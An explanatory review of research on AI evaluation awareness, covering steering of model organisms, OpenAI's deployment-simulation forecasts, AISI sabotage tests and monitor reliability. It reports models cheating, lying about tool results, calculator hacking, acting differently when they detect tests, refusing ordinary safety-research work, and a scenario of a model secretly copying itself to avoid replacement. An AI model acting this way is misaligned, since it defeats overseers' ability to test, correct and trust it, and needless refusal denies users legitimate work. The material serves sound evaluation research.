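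An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) comes close to changing p alone. It gave models a programming task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The line may also have hinted at the behaviour the benchmark was looking for, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

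Models can also do worse when they detect a test. Infobae describes a study by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in 57–84% of test attempts and 5–24% of real cases.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they detected the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly identified the purpose, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as an attack. The real cases matched the test only roughly, and a model that reads a warning carefully may be more likely both to guess the purpose and to obey. Still, f(x,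 p) is too simple for these models, because their behaviour also depends on what they take the test to measure.

A tendency to please the tester could explain such results without any plan to escape detection. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering a small OpenAI model towards sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming. This is a reason not to treat evaluation awareness as a sign of hidden goals. But if a model behaves well only to please a tester, its test results are still a poor guide to how it behaves when no tester is present.

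### Steering a model with a planted habit

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, researchers could try to make it treat the test as real. To check whether this works, they need to know how the model behaves in deployment. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues built a model whose behaviour in deployment they knew.

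According to Donnelly and colleagues, the model writes Python type hints during evaluations and leaves them out in deployment. Type hints are harmless notes in a program that state what kind of value, such as a number or text, each part expects. The model also treats any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Hua and colleagues could therefore add or remove a known cue and count the type hints.

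Their countermeasure changes the model's activations. Heidari and colleagues, who rebuilt it for their own probes, explain how to find the direction. It uses 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt says that the model is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. For each pair, the researchers subtract the activations for the evaluator from those for the user, a_user − a_evaluator, and average the 16 differences to get a direction v. During a test, they replace each activation h with

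h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. This is meant to raise p while leaving the task alone. The prompts say only who the model is talking to, so a tester can write them without knowing which habit depends on the answer.

Steering towards deployment reduced the type hints. Because the researchers had planted the habit, they knew that this brought the model closer to its real deployment behaviour. The result shows that the countermeasure can work on one harmless habit with a known cue. But damage to the model's coding ability could also reduce type hints, so it helps to compare steering with a plain instruction and with steering in the opposite direction.

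### Cues that the model picks up itself

Donnelly and colleagues made both comparisons on a new model organism, using the same steering direction. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most discussion of tests from the model's reasoning.

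The model responds to signs of a test that the original Qwen already recognised, mainly the format of exam questions, rather than to a company name or any other single cue. Training still influenced these signs somewhat, because the researchers reinforced the symbol on benchmark questions where the model had already used it.

The table shows the percentage of answers in which the symbol appeared. In every column, the instructions identify the model as a member of the fictional family.

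| Source of the prompts | No steering | Steered towards deployment | Told it is deployed | Told it is not being evaluated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 79.1 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 37.9 | 61.0 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat (real users' prompts) | 14.8 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

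Steering almost eliminated the symbol where it was already uncommon, but left it on nine out of ten MMLU exam questions. The effect may have been similarly strong in both cases. Steering reduced the odds of the symbol about 34-fold on MMLU and 19-fold on WildChat, but the odds on MMLU started at more than 300 to 1. The effect was weaker on BBH, where the odds fell only about threefold. Steering in the opposite direction raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, which would be hard to explain as damage to the model.

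Telling the model plainly that it was not being evaluated worked better than steering on all five of these sets of prompts. This may not carry over to a model that misbehaves strategically. Donnelly's model gains nothing by doubting the statement, but a strategic model could, because a tester can write the same sentence in any test.

The direction that worked best for steering was nearly useless for detection. Its median AUROC for predicting the symbol just before the model began to reason was 0.485 over four sets of prompts, about the same as guessing. The best of ten probes reached 0.661, and the best of the other white-box methods reached 0.717. These two figures are optimistic because they come from the methods that happened to do best in this test. A tester could therefore steer a model towards its deployment behaviour without being able to tell when it had recognised a test or whether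 the steering had been strong enough.

The model rarely produced the symbol when acting as an agent with tools. On one test of harmful agent tasks, it did so in 6.3% of cases even after the researchers told it that it was being evaluated. The results therefore provide little evidence about how steering affects agents, whose actions in deployment can do the most direct harm.

### Steering when nobody knows the answer

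Developers already use similar steering on models whose behaviour in deployment they don't know. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its stated awareness of being tested, and that this made misaligned actions more likely in some tests. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that steering modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse but had limited effects elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, lists a similar pattern, with little change in deception or power-seeking.

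These increases may mean that the unsteered tests made the models look safer than they are. Or suspicion may be part of how a model recognises misuse, as Anthropic suggests, in which case steering removes a safeguard that would also operate in deployment. Tests on a model organism with known deployment behaviour could show which explanation is right for that organism, but not for Claude.

The absence of a change is no easier to interpret. In the invented example, steering that raised p from 0.8 to 0.88 would have no visible effect, because the model misbehaves only above 0.9. A tester would see the same result with a model that never misbehaves. To rule out hidden misbehaviour, the tester would need to know that the steering had taken p past the threshold, and the white-box methods that Donnelly and colleagues tried can't yet show this. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails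 as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

### What an ensemble of unresponsive models leaves out

Mallen's quirky models answer wrongly for Bob whether or not anyone is testing them, and Pando's models apply their rules in every case. An ensemble of such models can show how a method performs on new tasks, but it does not involve p. Suppose a method succeeds on 90% of these models and fails on every model that changes its behaviour outside tests. If a quarter of real systems change their behaviour this way and the method succeeds on 90% of the rest, it will succeed on 67.5% of real systems overall.

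Every method that takes behaviour in tests as typical errs in the same direction, because a response to testing raises R_U and leaves R_S unchanged. White-box methods can err this way too. For example, a probe fitted to activations from tests has data only from low values of p, so it may miss a state that appears only at high values. An ensemble would be more informative if its members responded to different cues at different thresholds, and if some behaved worse in tests, as models in OpenAI's study did. It should also include some models that don't respond to testing, so that a method can't score well by reporting hidden behaviour in every model. Narrow fine-tuning leaves its own traces, so researchers would need to plant the responses in more than one way.

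Testers can also try to raise p without changing the model, by making tests harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that replaying real conversations brought signs of awareness to within 2.6 times their rate in real use. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. A model that knows enough about its own circumstances could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however convincing the details are.

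## Deployment Simulation: forecasts checked against real use after release

The testbeds so far got their ground truth from a simulation, a planted rule or an exhaustive count. A developer about to release a new model has none of these, but can record a forecast of the model's behaviour and score it against real use after release. OpenAI researchers tested their method for doing this, Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

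### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave in ChatGPT while people are still using GPT-5.2. The method has five steps.

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
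4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have another model count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the rates.

Nobody has to write test prompts, so the sample can include situations that no tester would have thought of. The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't capture how a real user's reaction might change the rest of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, though, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

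The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers left out conversations that had file attachments or came from business accounts, the programming tool Codex, or other companies' software that uses OpenAI's models, so the results describe only part of the models' use.

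The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as misreporting what a tool returned.

### How good the forecasts were

For a forecast f and a real rate r, the researchers measure error as the larger of f/r and r/f. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that is twice or half the real rate scores 2. To avoid dividing by zero, they calculate the rate for K cases in N replies as (K + ½)/(N + 1).

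The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the previous one. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Models fail on these far more often than in ordinary use, so the researchers fitted a line to the logarithms of three earlier models' test and real failure rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's real rate. This method covers only nine kinds of content, and a line fitted to three points can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent crime, so the predicted rate was 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4.

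OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's median error over three releases was 1.5. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last two columns give the errors from the simulation and from assuming no change.

| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Simulation error | No-change error |
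| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

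The forecast for lying about tools is the most impressive, because the rate tripled and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. But in the main planned test, which covered all 20 behaviours, the simulation did not beat the assumption that rates would stay the same (p = 0.66). The test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of cases, so common behaviours counted more. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. Without the fabricated facts category, the average would have favoured the simulation.

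The researchers put more weight on behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation beat the no-change forecast on 8 of these 11 behaviours and on 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change. This selection also favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 on every behaviour selected.

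The comparison with Challenging Prompts avoids this problem because both methods are used to predict change. Among harmful-content categories with large changes over the three releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the test could not detect any change.

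The simulation predicted the size of GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not count this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the real rates. They also revised the simulation's forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The forecasts they registered before the release were not significantly more accurate than either alternative.

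### Why some forecasts failed

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear in GPT-5.4, but it was three times as common as in GPT-5.2.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after the release. Let A be the forecast rate, from GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations. Let B be the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and C the real rate. Then

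A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

A/B reflects the change in what people were saying to the model. B/C reflects faults in the replay, because B and C use the same model and conversations. The change in conversations caused at most about a 2.5-fold error, so most of the 21-fold error must have come from the replay. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed.

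OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median replay error of 1.2 for GPT-5.5. This is encouraging, but it measures only B/C, while forecast error also includes the effect of changes in what people ask.

Those changes were probably modest in this study, because the models came out a few months apart and people used them in similar ways. Even so, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, partly because OpenAI was updating the models' instructions. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts. But a new tool or ability could lead people to make requests that appear in no earlier conversations, and the researchers say their results should not be taken as evidence about such changes.

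One experiment had newer models replay 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The researchers compared the results with real rates in ChatGPT. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. In 63.9% of cases, the replays also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside auditors could use WildChat to make rough forecasts without access to a developer's data, at least for chatbots.

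### Whether models recognise a replay

Real conversations should contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones. To check this, the researchers gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's behaviour to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from six groups of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.12% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of real ones.

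GPT-5.2 flagged real conversations as tests just as often as it flagged replays, so the 5.12% figure does not mean that it detected one replay in 20. It often flagged real conversations because a user was informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork. With the ordinary tests, it relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py".

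GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of replays and 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 26.8% of tests for scheming. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that in real use, too, tool errors and unexpected file changes can make a model suspect it is being tested.

Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the clues that come from a test's format. However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations in this experiment. In a forecast, the new model takes over from an older one, and it might notice that the earlier replies are not in its usual style. The experiment also didn't test how a model behaves in situations that don't occur in ordinary conversations.

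In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, AISI researchers tried to make such situations realistic by simulating the programming agent Claude Code working inside an AI company. They used an improved version of Petri, in which a second model plays the user and invents the tools' output. To test how realistic the simulation was, they summarised tasks from records of their own staff using Claude Code and ran those tasks through it. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to be a test.

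Three Claude models could not reliably detect the simulation when the tasks were ordinary. Most did worse than guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the researchers used the simulation to test whether models would sabotage safety research, all three could tell those transcripts from ordinary use. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* says that models can still do this reliably when asked. The models' reasoning often mentioned that the tests involved sensitive, high-stakes work.

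AISI's improvements thus removed many clues in the simulated surroundings but left those in the task. The researchers argue that suspicion caused by the task would do little harm if models got the same tasks in real use, since they would be equally suspicious there. That seems right, but AISI compared sensitive tests with ordinary real work, so a model could score well at telling them apart just by calling every sensitive task a test. To find out whether a model can distinguish tests from equally sensitive real work, researchers would need records of real safety research at an AI company.

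AISI found no sabotage by any of the Claude models or by GPT-5. A model that sabotages research only when it is confident of escaping detection would produce the same result. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research, and there is some evidence that this also happens outside tests. Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help AISI staff with their real work, once when they wanted help reformatting descriptions of the test scenarios.

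### Replaying the work of an agent

An AI agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading and changing files. A developer can't safely let an unreleased model repeat these actions on live systems, because it might cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools. This simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

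The researchers tried this on about 120,000 Codex tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. They showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated continuation as the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

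This shows that the simulation can fool GPT-5.4, but a more capable model might notice more. The original conversation is also less useful to the simulator when the new model acts very differently from the old one, which is when some of the most important new misbehaviour could occur.

Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do, often with a list of possible answers, instead of running an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that these answers are a poor guide to how an agent based on the same model would act.

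In one example, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent actually in that position might instead receive a stream of lunch plans, documents and office chat, with one email mentioning an update. It would have to work out for itself that the email was about its own replacement and that it could copy itself.

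Agents differ from questionnaire respondents in other ways. They can combine many small actions instead of picking an answer, and they adapt to what happens after each step. The software around the model can also give it a memory and prompt it to plan. Anyone who infers an agent's behaviour from a questionnaire has to assume that none of these differences matters much.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence against this assumption. In one study, models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried out the same requests when acting as agents, even without a jailbreak. In another, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Models also often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model gives two different answers about what it would do in the same situation, at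 least one must be wrong.

Some of their other evidence shows only that agents are more capable than chatbots, which is less relevant to whether agents are safe. They call their evidence preliminary and say the question is still open. Their criticism does not apply to studies that use questionnaires only to find out what a model knows about ethics.

Deployment Simulation avoids the main fault of questionnaires, because the model responds to a real conversation instead of describing what it would do. But the ChatGPT forecasts are based on single replies, so they are not good evidence about agents. The Codex experiment is better evidence, though it covers only work by OpenAI's employees. Neither experiment included the use of agents that other companies can build from the same models with different tools and instructions.

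### Rare harms and unreliable labels

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. By the rule of three, even a sample that large with no failures would be consistent with a rate as high as three in a million. The researchers suggest a form of importance sampling that favours risky conversations. This would not help with a harm that only a new ability makes possible and that no old conversation would bring out.

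The graders can also be wrong, and comparing the forecast with the later measurement may not reveal their mistakes because the same graders produce both. If a grader misses half of all harmful replies both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate while both are half the true rate. Some graders rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, so they would miss deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

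Errors that affect one model more than another can distort a comparison between them. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI says that removing personal details from conversations may cause its grader to flag fabricated facts where there are none, and that this may affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. In the planned test, the fabricated facts category also worsened the simulation's average result more than any other category.

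Detecting misbehaviour that nobody has defined is even harder. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their automated search would have caught it before release. This is a single success, and the behaviour was fairly common. The search found no new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, which the researchers take as evidence that none occurred more than about three times per 100,000 replies. Their estimate assumes that the search finds every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

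OpenAI tested a similar ability in its monitor for internal coding agents. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The researchers removed the description of a known kind of misbehaviour from its instructions and checked whether it could still recognise examples. Of the cases that deserved a 3, the monitor rated 95% at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed most of these. With the full instructions, the monitor rated 97.6% of such cases at 3 or above, although this figure is based on only 21 transcripts. If the two results are comparable, removing the description raised the share of missed cases from 2.4% to more than 50%, a degradation ratio above 20.

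### Asking developers to predict test results

Developers could also test their understanding of a model before release. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an article for the AI policy organisation GovAI, Chan proposes *prediction evaluations*, in which someone sees the results of one set of tests and predicts the results of another.

In Chan's main example, a developer needs a regulator's permission to release a model. The regulator looks at the developer's test results and prepares new tests of the same general kind, with more varied inputs. It describes the new tests to the developer but doesn't let the developer run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task, and the regulator then runs the tests and scores the predictions.

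If the developer predicts little better than chance, it probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new cases. The regulator might then require more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release. A developer could predict poorly even if the model behaved safely in every test, so a prediction evaluation can reveal poor understanding that a safety score would not.

Chance needs to be defined carefully, because if the model passes 95 tests out of 100, someone who always predicts a pass will be right 95% of the time without understanding anything. Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. OpenAI's no-change forecast serves a similar purpose. The simulation did not beat that forecast overall, which is more informative than the high correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real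 rates. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a no-change forecast would probably correlate well with the real rates.

Chan acknowledges that running more tests might be simpler than asking for predictions, and that perhaps nobody can predict such results well. Punishing developers for underestimating a model's dangerous abilities could also encourage them to exaggerate every estimate. Chan suggests that regulators could also judge the reasoning behind the predictions. Because both sets of results come from tests, a developer could still predict them perfectly for a model that recognises every test and behaves differently in real use.

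Deployment Simulation goes further by checking its forecasts against real use, but OpenAI chooses the conversations, runs the graders and decides when to revise the method. The researchers reduced the risk of bias by registering their hypotheses and reporting their corrections, including one that counted against them. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Outsiders can check calculations like these, but they can't check the private conversations behind them.

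OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce prohibited sexual content about 40% more often than GPT-5.5, though still in only 0.07% of replies. But OpenAI says it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much for the later measurements to be comparable. It says that making such checks possible will be a priority for future system cards. An outside body could require a developer to keep the original graders and software until it has scored the forecasts made with them.
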